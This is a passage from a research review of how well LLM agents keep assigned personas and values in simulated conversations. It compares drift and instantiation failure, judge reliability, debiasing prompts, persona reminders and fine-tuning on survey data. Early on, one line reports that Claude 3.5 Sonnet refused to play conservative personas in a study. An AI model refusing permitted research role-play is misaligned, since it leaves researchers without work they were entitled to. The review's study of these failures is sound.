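Like-minded pairs make a good test of drift because neither agent has an opponent who could persuade it. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) ran such pairs on nine models and eight topics, with 50 conversations of 20 messages for each combination. Another model classified the stance of each message. Agents, especially conservative ones, often ended up arguing for the other side, and the shifts grew as the conversation went on. Standard bias questionnaires did not reveal the problem.

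Part of that growth may come from the set-up. When the classifier detected a new stance, the program rewrote the agent's prompt to match, so a single lukewarm message could change the persona for the rest of the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives at all, which is a clear instantiation failure.

Some echo chambers polarise agents rather than moderate them. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), this happened to agents that started with a stance and a reason for it. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) found that two allied agents did not polarise when they talked alone, but did on some topics when a neutral agent joined them. Two Republican agents hardened on illegal immigration, and two Democratic agents on gun violence and abortion. The partisans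 were instructed to win over the neutral agent, so having someone to persuade may have kept them on their side. Without a neutral agent, one of the two Republican agents often dropped its persona and took the opposing view.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, tried to separate persuasion from the model's own leaning. They used six models and had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, on subjects from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent received a starting opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree), and the researchers asked for its opinion again after each of five rounds. They then fitted a statistical model in which four influences can shift an opinion:

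- the partner's current opinion
- a fixed point for each topic, to which agents move whatever their partner thinks
- a tendency to agree with whatever statement the question contains
- the opening opinion of the agent that spoke first.

Opinions usually settled after one or two exchanges, often close to the answer the model gives without any persona. The fixed point was generally the strongest influence, followed by the partner's opinion. For GPT-4o and Grok, the two most capable models tested, the partner's opinion mattered at least as much as the fixed point, and opinions moved least overall. So agents respond to each other, and the pull towards the default was probably strongest in the weaker models that Taubenfeld and colleagues used (GPT-3.5 and two small open models).

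If agents drift towards the model's default views, agents without personas should hardly move, because they start with those views. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, in groups of two or three without personas. They debated 50 questions on political and social issues. In 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, the model chose the same answer at the end as at the start. Its tone was much less stable. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies when the prompt told them to look for common ground, but in 10 to 19 per cent when it told them to challenge each other. A researcher who judged drift by how agreeable a transcript sounds would mistake these changes in tone for changes in opinion. The stable answers fit the idea that agents drift towards the default, but newer models may also just be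 harder to move, and Qian did not run the same debates with personas.

### The World Values Survey study

Atif and colleagues could estimate both errors because each of their personas had assigned values. They used ten survey answers from each real respondent to place the persona at either end or in the middle of two value scales (traditional to secular, and survival to self-expression). The 1,238 agents held 3,895 conversations on topics that suited their occupations, such as irrigation limits for farm workers and the cost of university for students. Each agent had about six conversations on average, of about ten turns each, with partners from other cultural backgrounds.

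Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each agent's statements and placed the agent on a five-step version of each scale, once for the first two conversations and once for the whole history. Under the strict criterion, an agent assigned to one end of a scale counted as faithful only if it leaned that way or was strongly committed to it. The lenient criterion also accepted a "balanced" placement. Atif and colleagues counted an agent as drifting when its overall placement differed from its first one under the chosen criterion.

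| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful at first, strict | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Faithful at first, lenient | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Drifted, strict | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Drifted, lenient | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Balanced on both scales at the end (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

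By the strict measure, most agents had the wrong values in their first two conversations, and very few changed afterwards. The moderate group shrank with all three models, by about a third with GPT-4o and by two thirds with Gemma. The most common error turned a persona that was traditional on one scale and balanced on the other into one that was traditional and concerned with survival. It affected 12.8 per cent of all personas with GPT-4o and about 21 per cent with the other two models.

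Atif and colleagues attribute this distortion to repeated interaction, but their drift figures count against that. They compared the assigned values with the final ones, so their measure combines initial error with later drift. With strict drift at 6.4 per cent or less, most of the displacement must already have been present in the first two conversations. The topics may also have contributed, because pensions, unemployment benefits and water shortages lead almost anyone to argue about security, and a judge could easily mistake such arguments for a survival-oriented outlook.

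Communication style was the strongest and most consistent predictor of failure. A persuasive style multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by 5.04 with GPT-4o, 3.29 with Gemini and 3.26 with Gemma. If a GPT-4o agent without that style had a 50 per cent risk of failing, an otherwise similar agent with it would have a risk of about 83 per cent. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade brings out a general habit of arguing well, which competes with the persona.

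Unwillingness to listen may matter as much as the attempt to persuade. In the study, the persuasive style also meant low receptiveness, so these agents demanded evidence before they would consider another view. Agents that were neither persuasive nor receptive also failed more often with GPT-4o and Gemini, while receptive agents did better with Gemma.

Atif and colleagues also ran the conversations with all demographic details removed from the personas, leaving only the assigned values. Strict faithfulness was 71 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.3 per cent for Gemini and 39 per cent for Gemma. These scores were much higher than with full personas, especially for GPT-4o, which had scored 44.2 per cent, but the mix of personas may explain some of the difference. The test used only 82 agents, chosen to cover all nine combinations of values evenly. This cut the share of personas balanced on both scales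 from about a fifth to about a ninth, and personas without a clear leaning were the most likely to fail in the main study.

Demographic details may well interfere with assigned values, but the size of the effect is unknown. A fair comparison would use the results for the same 82 agents with their full personas. The accompanying rise in drift is also weak evidence, since GPT-4o's 3.7 per cent represents three agents.

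### Do the two results conflict?

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that agents drifted from initially distinct positions, whereas Atif and colleagues found that agents were wrong from the start and did not change. Much of this difference could come from the choice of baseline.

Taubenfeld and colleagues took their first rating before anyone had spoken. Atif and colleagues took theirs from two whole conversations, in which an average agent speaks about ten times. In the debates, most of the movement was over after each agent had spoken once. The agent in the earlier example has an assigned position of 2 and rates itself 3 before the debate, 6 after one round and 7 at the end. If the researcher takes 6 instead of 3 as the starting point, the instantiation error rises from 1 to 4 and the drift falls from 4 to 1, so the same behaviour is classified as instantiation failure instead of drift.

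Other features of the World Values Survey study also keep its drift figures low. The overall placement includes the first two conversations, which make up about a third of an average agent's history. Moving from "strongly traditional" to "leaning traditional" apparently does not count as drift, since both labels satisfy the strict criterion. The prompt also describes values as "deeply ingrained" and changing only with time and repeated engagement, whereas the debaters in the 2024 study had no such instruction. An agent that has already reached the model's default by its second conversation is also unlikely to move much further.

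Drift could also occur within each conversation and disappear before the next. Every new conversation starts from the original persona and summaries of earlier conversations, so an agent might return to its assigned values each time and then drift from them again. A judge that gives one placement for the whole history would miss this pattern.

Instantiation failure still occurs. Brockers and colleagues asked agents for their opinions before the discussion began, and some had already failed to adopt their assigned position, particularly if it was extreme. The World Values Survey study cannot show how much of the total error comes from instantiation failure and how much from drift. Its results support only the claim that most of the error occurs before the third conversation, which is narrower than the claim in its title.

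The opposite confusion is also possible. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, then had agents replay the discussions in the participants' place. The people gave private opinions before and after the discussion and posted short public messages during it. In the groups held back for testing, the spread of private opinion within a group (its standard deviation on a six-point scale) fell by an average of 0.10 among people and 0.34 among agents run on a small Llama model. The spread of public opinion fell by 0.08 among people and 0.18 among agents. One participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but the agent standing in for that person announced a change of mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

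The prompt gave each of these agents the participant's real starting opinion, so the agent did not have to produce its own. If an agent would never have expressed that opinion, even without a discussion, its error shows up as drift. Still, the comparison measures how much people's opinions move, which the other studies do not. People do shift towards their discussion partners, so an agent that never changed its mind would also be unrealistic.

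### How far can the ratings be trusted?

An agent that rates itself has its persona in the prompt, so it can give the expected answer regardless of how it has behaved. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of ADHD, and each agent chatted with a neutral partner for 18 turns. The agents rated their own symptoms from 0 to 36, and three observer models rated the same symptoms from the transcript. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings of agents with strong symptoms rose by 0.2 points while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5, a drift that a study based on self-ratings would have missed.

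The two methods also gave different starting scores. At turn 6, the agents with strong symptoms scored 28.2 when they rated themselves and 17.5 when observers rated them. The measured instantiation error therefore depends on who does the rating, as measured drift does.

The observers' ratings could have fallen even if the agents kept their personas, because the later turns may have offered fewer occasions to show symptoms, and the raters may treat a long transcript differently from a short one. Five psychologists gave scores very close to the model raters' scores, but they checked 20 single accounts of a working day and none of the long chats. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found a fall of 4.0 points in unscripted conversations and only 0.1 in scripted ones, which suggests that much of the decline depends on how the conversation unfolds.

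The self-ratings in the 2024 debates changed even though the personas stayed in the prompt, so this weakness would, if anything, have hidden some of the drift. Another weakness could have exaggerated the drift. Brockers and colleagues found that some models tend to agree with both a statement and its negation, which could raise ratings of how serious any problem is. But that tendency cannot explain the debate on illegal immigration, where Republican agents' ratings fell towards the middle. Bandaru and colleagues also replaced the self-ratings with an outside judge and again found Republican agents moving towards the others.

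Outside judges are more reliable for some tasks than for others. Coppolillo and colleagues checked their classifier against 1,000 messages they had labelled by hand, and it scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. But it only had to decide whether a message supported a particular statement, which is much easier than inferring someone's values from a conversation about retail jobs.

Atif and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 40 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.41, while GPT-5.2, the other candidate, reached only 0.10. Gemini's agreement was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other. The annotators came from different cultural backgrounds, and Gemini's ratings seem to reflect one annotator's interpretation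 of values more than the other's. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and rely on the contrast between frequent early failure and rare drift.

But an unreliable judge could produce part of that contrast. If it misreads a faithful agent, the agent counts as an instantiation failure. The judge places the agent's early and late values in a single pass over the same history, so it will probably make the same mistake twice and find no drift. Judging the early and late conversations separately, in random order, would remove this problem.

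Even a reliable rating can change for reasons unrelated to other agents. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents reconsider exam questions on which they had disagreed. In 37 per cent of cases, an agent changed its answer without seeing anyone else's. In 29.3 per cent of the remaining cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Opinions may be steadier than answers to hard exam questions, particularly questions picked because the agents disagreed. But without a control group of agents that reconsider alone, a debate study cannot show how much of the drift comes from the conversation.

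## What can prompting fix, and where does it stop?

Researchers have tried to reduce both instantiation failure and value drift with prompts. Changing the format or content of the persona should help an agent start with the right views, and repeating the persona during a conversation should help it keep them. Researchers have also told models to avoid prejudice, to prevent harm rather than improve fidelity.

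### One persona, three formats

The table shows the same invented person in three common formats, each leading up to a survey question.

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | The start of an interview. Asked about age and work, the participant replies, "I'm 58 and I drive a bus in Leeds." The interviewer then asks how worried the participant is about climate change, and the transcript breaks off. |
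| First person | "I am 58 and I drive a bus in Leeds. When people ask how worried I am about climate change, I tell them that I am" |
| "Answer as if" | "Answer as if you were a 58-year-old bus driver from Leeds. How worried are you about climate change?" |

The first two formats suit base models and should make the model speak as the driver instead of describing bus drivers. The "answer as if" format suits post-trained models. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares a prompt of this kind with one that has no persona, which shows whether the persona changes the answers.

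Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared the interview format with "You are a ..." and "Think of a ..." on five post-trained models. They also varied whether the prompt conveyed race and gender through explicit labels or only through a title and surname. The interview format and the names both led to less stereotyped self-descriptions. OLMo 2 32B wrote 72 per cent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English when an English prompt told it directly whom to be, but none in the interview format.

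Survey answers improved less. With explicit labels, the interview format cut the best model's Wasserstein distance from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Two larger models did worse than random. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, put over 99.9 per cent of its probability on a single option in 88 per cent of cases. It was good at finding the majority opinion, so its main problem was a lack of variety, which a new format wouldn't obviously fix.

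### How much should a persona contain?

A longer persona doesn't always help, even though it should leave less for the model's defaults to fill in. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) measured the variety of opinions that seven models expressed on 100 open questions from real chats. One sentence naming an occupation produced most of the gain in variety over having no persona. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location brought no consistent improvement, and in three models it reduced variety. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Yao didn't measure accuracy, so a prompt that widens the range of opinions may still produce the wrong range.

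The best evidence for rich personas comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then prompted a model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version) with different material about each person and had it predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey.

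With demographic details in the prompt, the model predicted participants' survey answers with 60.4 per cent accuracy. A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves gave 59.7 per cent, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3. Accuracy rose to 69.4 per cent with the interview transcript, 69.3 with the person's answers to other survey questions, and 72.8 with both. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the combined prompt closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic prompt's accuracy and that benchmark.

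Prompting with interviews and survey answers also reduced the caricature and uniformity common in simulated populations. The spread of answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the human standard deviation. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. But predictions of choices in games with real money did not improve, with an average error on a scale from 0 to 1 of 0.29 for the combined prompt and 0.27 for demographics alone.

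*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found no gain from interview transcripts in predicting responses to moral dilemmas either. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the adults then answered 25 questions in which values conflict. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0 per cent accuracy from the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Always predicting the majority answer was 40.7 per cent accurate. According to another model's analysis of the errors on multiple-choice questions, 85 per cent occurred where the transcript contained nothing to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives.

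These results are compatible if an interview helps only when it covers the subject of the question. In the larger study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Knowing that someone is conscientious isn't enough to predict whether they would report a friend for cheating. This may also be why personal details hardly improved predictions of behaviour in the Psych-201 experiments.

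**Example answers** show the model a pattern of responses instead of describing the people who gave them. In Park, Zou and colleagues' study, giving the model a person's survey answers worked as well as giving it a two-hour interview. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a specially built simulator with two Claude models that had a few examples in their prompts. On opinion surveys, the total variation distance from the human answers was about 0.06 for all three. On new questions, the prompted models came closer to the human answers, at 0.037 and 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the simulator. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the examples contributed.

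The model answered questions alone in all of these tests. It is still unknown whether a rich persona keeps its advantage through weeks of simulated conversation.

### Telling the model not to be biased

An explicit warning names a bias and tells the model to avoid it, while a self-check has the model review its first answer. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested both, and several other methods, on four models. The models' main task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic greeted the receptionist because he was in a good mood", the pronoun could refer to either person, and a model that usually picks the mechanic is relying on a stereotype. Half of the 3,160 sentences were ambiguous in this way, and the rest had a correct answer.

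For each occupation $j$, they calculated

$$b_j = P(\text{choose } j \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{choose } j \mid \text{female pronoun}).$$

If a model picks the mechanic 80 per cent of the time with "he" and 30 per cent with "she", its bias for that occupation, $b_j$, is 50 percentage points. The overall size of the bias is the average of $|b_j|$ over 40 occupations. The researchers measured $b_j$ first from how the model completed bare sentences, then with a prompt that turned each sentence into a multiple-choice question. They defined bias transfer as the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values. Without a debiasing prompt, this correlation was at least 0.94 in every model.

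The table gives the average bias in percentage points, with the correlation in brackets. In the placeholder method, the model first answers with neutral terms in place of the original ones, then answers the original question. The last method puts a reversed stereotype before the question, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
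|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 (0.98) | 9.9 (0.94) | 28.2 (0.97) | 27.8 (0.98) |
| Explicit warning | 25.8 (0.96) | 11.8 (0.94) | 29.7 (0.98) | 27.1 (0.98) |
| Self-check and second answer | 29.6 (0.97) | 10.6 (0.95) | 29.6 (0.97) | 27.2 (0.98) |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.7 (0.69) | 6.0 (0.88) | 18.0 (0.93) | 16.4 (0.95) |
| Reversed stereotype | 18.1 (−0.62) | 29.0 (−0.80) | 15.5 (0.87) | 15.9 (−0.56) |

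(Mistral's baseline results match those of Llama 3 8B to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.)

Warnings and self-checks barely changed the bias, and increased it about as often as they reduced it. With one self-reflection prompt, Llama 3 70B rewrote the sentences instead of answering the questions. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt reliably prevents transfer across models.

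That is right about the pattern of bias, but the correlation doesn't measure its size. A prompt that halved every occupation's bias would leave the correlation at 1. The reversed stereotype turned Llama 3 70B's correlation strongly negative but tripled its average bias, because the model now favoured the opposite stereotypes. The placeholder method reduced the size of the bias in all four models, though Falcon's accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 92.8 to 77.1 per cent. When the researchers tried the method on Llama 3 8B with questions about other social groups, the correlation for age stayed at 0.97.

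Example answers didn't remove the pattern either. Llama 3 8B's average fell to 15.1 points when the researchers used 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, mostly from the occupations with the worst bias. But the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above no matter how they varied the examples.

Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. Their evidence is weak, because Llama 3 70B had the highest reasoning score but kept a higher correlation under the placeholder method than the smaller Llama model. Their analysis of Mistral's internals is more informative. They found that the parts of the network that link occupations to pronouns behaved almost identically with and without the multiple-choice prompt, which would explain why the biases kept their order.

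All four models are old, and none was simulating a person. Even so, the poor results for warnings agree with *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that the effects of such prompts were superficial and inconsistent between settings.

### Supplying context and goals

A model can also misjudge people because it gives too little weight to their situation or purpose. Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, tried to correct this in models that classify tweets about disasters. For example, Llama 3 classified one tweet as a request for help when its author was offering help, with a link for anyone whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire.

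The method first has the model write down the user's goal or a summary of the tweet. The model then reasons about the tweet with that text as a hint, and finally chooses a category. The goal should help it recognise the user's intent, and the summary should help it identify what the tweet is about.

The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives every category equal weight. On English tweets about two wildfires, adding the goal raised Llama 3's score from 80.8 to 88.7 for the first fire and from 82.5 to 86.2 for the second. Mistral gained less on the first fire (77.6 to 81.8) and more on the second (79.4 to 87.4). Gemma's largest gain was on tweets in Haitian Creole, from 51.7 to 65.4.

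The summary method did not always give the best results. Salemi and colleagues compared it with a self-check that told the model to remove bias from its answer. Gemma scored higher with the self-check than with the summary when identifying the subject of Spanish and Italian tweets. On the same Italian tweets, the self-check lowered Llama 3's score from 77.4 to 70.3, while the summary raised it to 81.2. A prompt that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

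The study measured bias only through classification accuracy, so it doesn't show that the extra step reduces bias. The step may simply make the model read more carefully. That could still be useful in a simulated society, where agents must keep interpreting each other's messages. But, as with memory summaries, any misreading in the hint would enter the agent's input as a fact.

### Reminding an agent who it is

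The obvious remedy for drift is to repeat the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, using four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the symptoms in the latest segment on a scale from 0 to 54.

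In some conversations, the program inserted a two-sentence reminder or the full persona after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, it intervened only when the score had moved too far from the agent's first rating. One version of this second method used another model to compare the agent's recent behaviour with that first rating and write a specific correction, such as an instruction to show more restlessness.

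| Prompt | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific correction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every prompt slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The 87 per cent figure slightly overstates the benefit because it leaves out the steep decline before the first correction. Over the whole conversation, specific corrections reduced the loss by about 61 per cent, from 19.9 points without any prompt to 7.7. Sending the short reminder or the full persona only after signs of drift worked no better overall than sending it on a fixed schedule.

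The specific corrections may also have improved the agents only on the symptoms being scored, since the same list of symptoms guided the corrections and produced the final score. Leins and colleagues also note that "stability is not validity". The corrections used the agent's own early behaviour as their target, so they would have preserved any wrong symptoms it started with.

### Why the effect wears off

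A persona is a small part of the model's input, which grows with every turn. The model uses all of this text to predict the next word, so the persona may have less influence as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also cites work in which instructions to debate made personas less stable, much as the persuasive style did in the World Values Survey simulation.

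Repeating the full persona text did not work as well as a specific correction, so agents seem to have trouble applying a persona to the situation at hand as well as keeping track of it over a long conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied the ordinary assistant persona in long coding sessions and found that compressing the earlier text did not reliably reset drift, while one short exchange restored the assistant's usual manner.

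The other competitor is the model default, which is still there at every reply. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, describe drift as a balance of forces. In a simplified version of their model, $D_t$ is the agent's distance from the intended behaviour at turn $t$, and

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a - bD_t - \delta.$$

Here $a$ is a constant push away from the intended behaviour, $b$ is the strength of the forces that limit drift, and $\delta$ is the effect of reminders. The distance settles at $(a - \delta)/b$, where the change is zero. With $a = 6$ and $b = 0.3$, it settles at 20 without reminders and at 17 if reminders subtract 0.9 per turn. Once the reminders stop, it climbs back to 20.

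Dongre and colleagues found a similar shift when they reminded simulated customers of their goals at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift by how far a model's predictions differed from GPT-4.1's, and for one Llama model the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In some runs drift resumed after the reminder. The ADHD agents showed no sign of settling by turn 28, so a stable resting level may not exist in every kind of conversation. Reminders to the ADHD agents also wore off quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points in intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 in intervals without one, although the second figure includes the early decline.

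A prompt can also change how an agent talks without changing what it chooses, as happened in Qian's debates. An agent warned about sexism might write equally warm job references for a man and a woman and still hire the man. To know whether a warning worked, researchers need to measure the decision as well as the wording.

### What prompting has in its favour

Prompting is the only option for many research groups because it needs neither the model's weights nor a large set of answers to train on. Developers of closed models don't release the weights, and many populations have no such set of answers.

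Prompting can also work very well when the right information is available. Park, Zou and colleagues put interviews and survey answers in the prompt, and the language model predicted people's answers about as accurately as a conventional statistical model (72.8 against 72.6 per cent). Unlike the prompted model, the statistical model had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions.

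Prompts are easy to check, because anyone can read the persona the researcher gave the agent. They are also easy to undo, so a researcher can delete one sentence, run the same population again and measure its effect.

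## What does fine-tuning fix, and what does it cost?

A prompt doesn't change a model's default behavior, so that behavior can return in any reply. Fine-tuning can change the default, in a way that depends on the training examples. Researchers have fine-tuned models on text written by simulated agents, answers from real survey groups, and choices people made in experiments. Agent-written text adds no new information about real people, so training on it can shift a model's opinions but gives no reason to expect them to become more accurate.

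### Training on an agent's own words

Taubenfeld and colleagues wanted to shift the political leaning of Mistral 7B without any outside data. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They wrote ten open questions about politics, such as how the US should handle immigration, and had the model write 90 more in the same neutral style. The questions went well beyond the subjects of the debates.
2. They gave the model a Republican persona and had it answer every question 20 times, with enough randomness that the answers differed.
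3. They trained the model on these 2,000 answers for one epoch, which means that it saw each answer once. The task was ordinary next-word prediction, and only a low-rank adapter changed.
4. They ran the debates again on the trained model, with the agents' original personas.

The table shows how serious a problem the default agent said racism was, on a scale from 0 to 10, in the last round of a debate. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday description.

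| Version of Mistral 7B | Racism rating | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0 | 83.6 |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 5.1 | 57.6 | 81.8 |
| Rank 64 | 4.3 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Rank 128 | 2.5 | 54.3 | 79.7 |
| Rank 256 | 1.9 | 48.6 | 73.8 |
| Preference training, rank 8 | 0.4 | 57.0 | 81.4 |

Larger adapters moved the leaning further and did more damage. The model's MMLU score fell from 59.0 to 48.6 per cent. Guessing among the four options scores 25 per cent, so the model lost about 31 per cent of its margin above guessing. The adapter's size may not be the only cause, because the researchers also varied a setting that controls how strongly the adapter changes the model's output.

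Preference training offered a much better trade-off. It adds a stage after next-word prediction in which the model receives a Republican and a Democratic answer to the same question, and training raises the probability of the Republican answer relative to the other. This brought the rating almost to zero and lowered the MMLU score by two points. A plausible reason is that two answers to the same question differ mainly in their politics, so the model learns little else from comparing them. Next-word prediction, by contrast, also trains the model to copy the phrasing of 2,000 rather similar answers.

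The study doesn't show that fine-tuning made the agents more accurate. It gives no human average for the rating, so we can't tell whether 0.4 or 8.4 better describes Americans. The training text also reflects how Mistral portrays Republicans, and if that portrayal is a caricature, training makes the caricature the default. After the Republican training, concern about climate change fell among Republican, Democratic and default agents alike.

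A simulated society that includes both parties would therefore need more than one slanted model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes OpinionGPT, which takes this approach with eleven adapters, each trained on the views of a different demographic group. This keeps the groups' views separate, but each adapter is still only as accurate as its training data.

### Training on survey answers

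Polls supply a target that agent-written text lacks. For each question and group, Suh and colleagues gave a base model a prompt naming the group and asking the question, then read off the probability it assigned to each answer letter. They adjusted an adapter to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_i p_H(i \mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_H(i \mid q,g)}{p_\theta(i \mid q,g)}\right],$$

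where $p_H$ is the share of group $g$ that chose option $i$ on question $q$, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that option, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and groups. The quantity in brackets is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions match.

The loss is larger when a model underestimates a minority than when it overestimates it by the same amount. Suppose a group splits 80 to 20, and one model predicts 99 and 1 per cent while another predicts 61 and 39. Both are 19 points off, so they have the same total variation distance from the group. But the loss is 0.43 for the first model and only 0.08 for the second. If a model gave the minority answer no probability, the loss would be infinite. Training therefore most strongly discourages the uniformity that post-training tends to produce.

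Training a model only to pick each group's most common answer does not push it to match the spread of answers within the group. Suh and colleagues compared their method with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines several models, each fine-tuned on text from a different community. Modular Pluralism failed to identify the most common answer 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for a prompted model. But its Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.285, far worse than the 0.178 obtained by giving every option an equal share.

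The training set, SubPOP, contains 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center polls. The researchers tested the models on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 other Pew questions on contentious subjects, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Resampling the human respondents gives an error of 0.031 on the Pew questions and 0.033 on the General Social Survey, which is treated as the floor. In the table, "gap closed" is the share of the error above that floor that training removed.

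| | Pew, prompted | Pew, fine-tuned | Gap closed | GSS, prompted | GSS, fine-tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 47% | 0.206 | 0.121 | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 49% | 0.196 | 0.113 | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.115 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 41% | 0.160 | 0.096 | 50% |

For Llama 3 70B on the Pew questions, the calculation is (0.138 − 0.094) / (0.138 − 0.031) = 0.044 / 0.107, or about 41 per cent. So even the best model kept more than half of the error that a perfect simulation would not have. (Suh and colleagues' summary mentions reductions of up to 46 per cent in the distance itself. The largest reduction in their main results is 42.)

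The prompted scores come from the interview format. The researchers also tried a first-person biography and an "answer as if" instruction, which gave Llama 3 70B a distance of 0.209 on the Pew questions, worse than assigning every answer an equal share. Adding five similar questions with their real answer distributions didn't help there. The test format may partly explain this, since the base models had to write their predictions in a strict data format that they handle poorly. Still, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights beat a prompted one with 70 billion by a clear margin.

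Suh and colleagues tested whether the gains came only from learning what American poll answers usually look like, whatever group the prompt names. They checked whether predictions matched a group's real answers best when the prompt named that group, and got worse when the prompt named a group with a more distant level of education. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B showed this pattern across six levels of education, although only two education groups were in its training data. The model showed no such pattern before fine-tuning.

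Fine-tuning improved results for groups missing from the training data almost as much as for those in it. With Llama 2 7B, training closed an average of 46.7 per cent of the gap for the 22 groups it covered, and 44.7 per cent for age groups, which it did not cover. Every group in the main comparison saw an improvement of between 38 and 54 per cent. Suh and colleagues attribute this consistency to the equal number of training examples per group.

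### Does the model add anything to its training data?

Anyone with enough survey answers to train a model could also use those answers directly. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) compared the two approaches, which most earlier studies had not done. They trained models on samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from each of five large surveys, then checked whether the models came closer to the full survey than the samples did. Because they defined groups by five or six characteristics at once, many groups in the samples were tiny and their answers were mostly noise.

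Ordinary fine-tuning of the SubPOP kind barely passed this test. Averaged over the five surveys, the Wasserstein distance from the full results was 0.135 for the raw sample, 0.121 for Qwen3 4B after training, and 0.139 for Llama 3 8B, slightly worse than the sample. With Qwen3 4B, between 48 and 63 per cent of groups were closer to the truth than the sample, so for any one group, training was not much more likely to improve the estimate than to worsen it.

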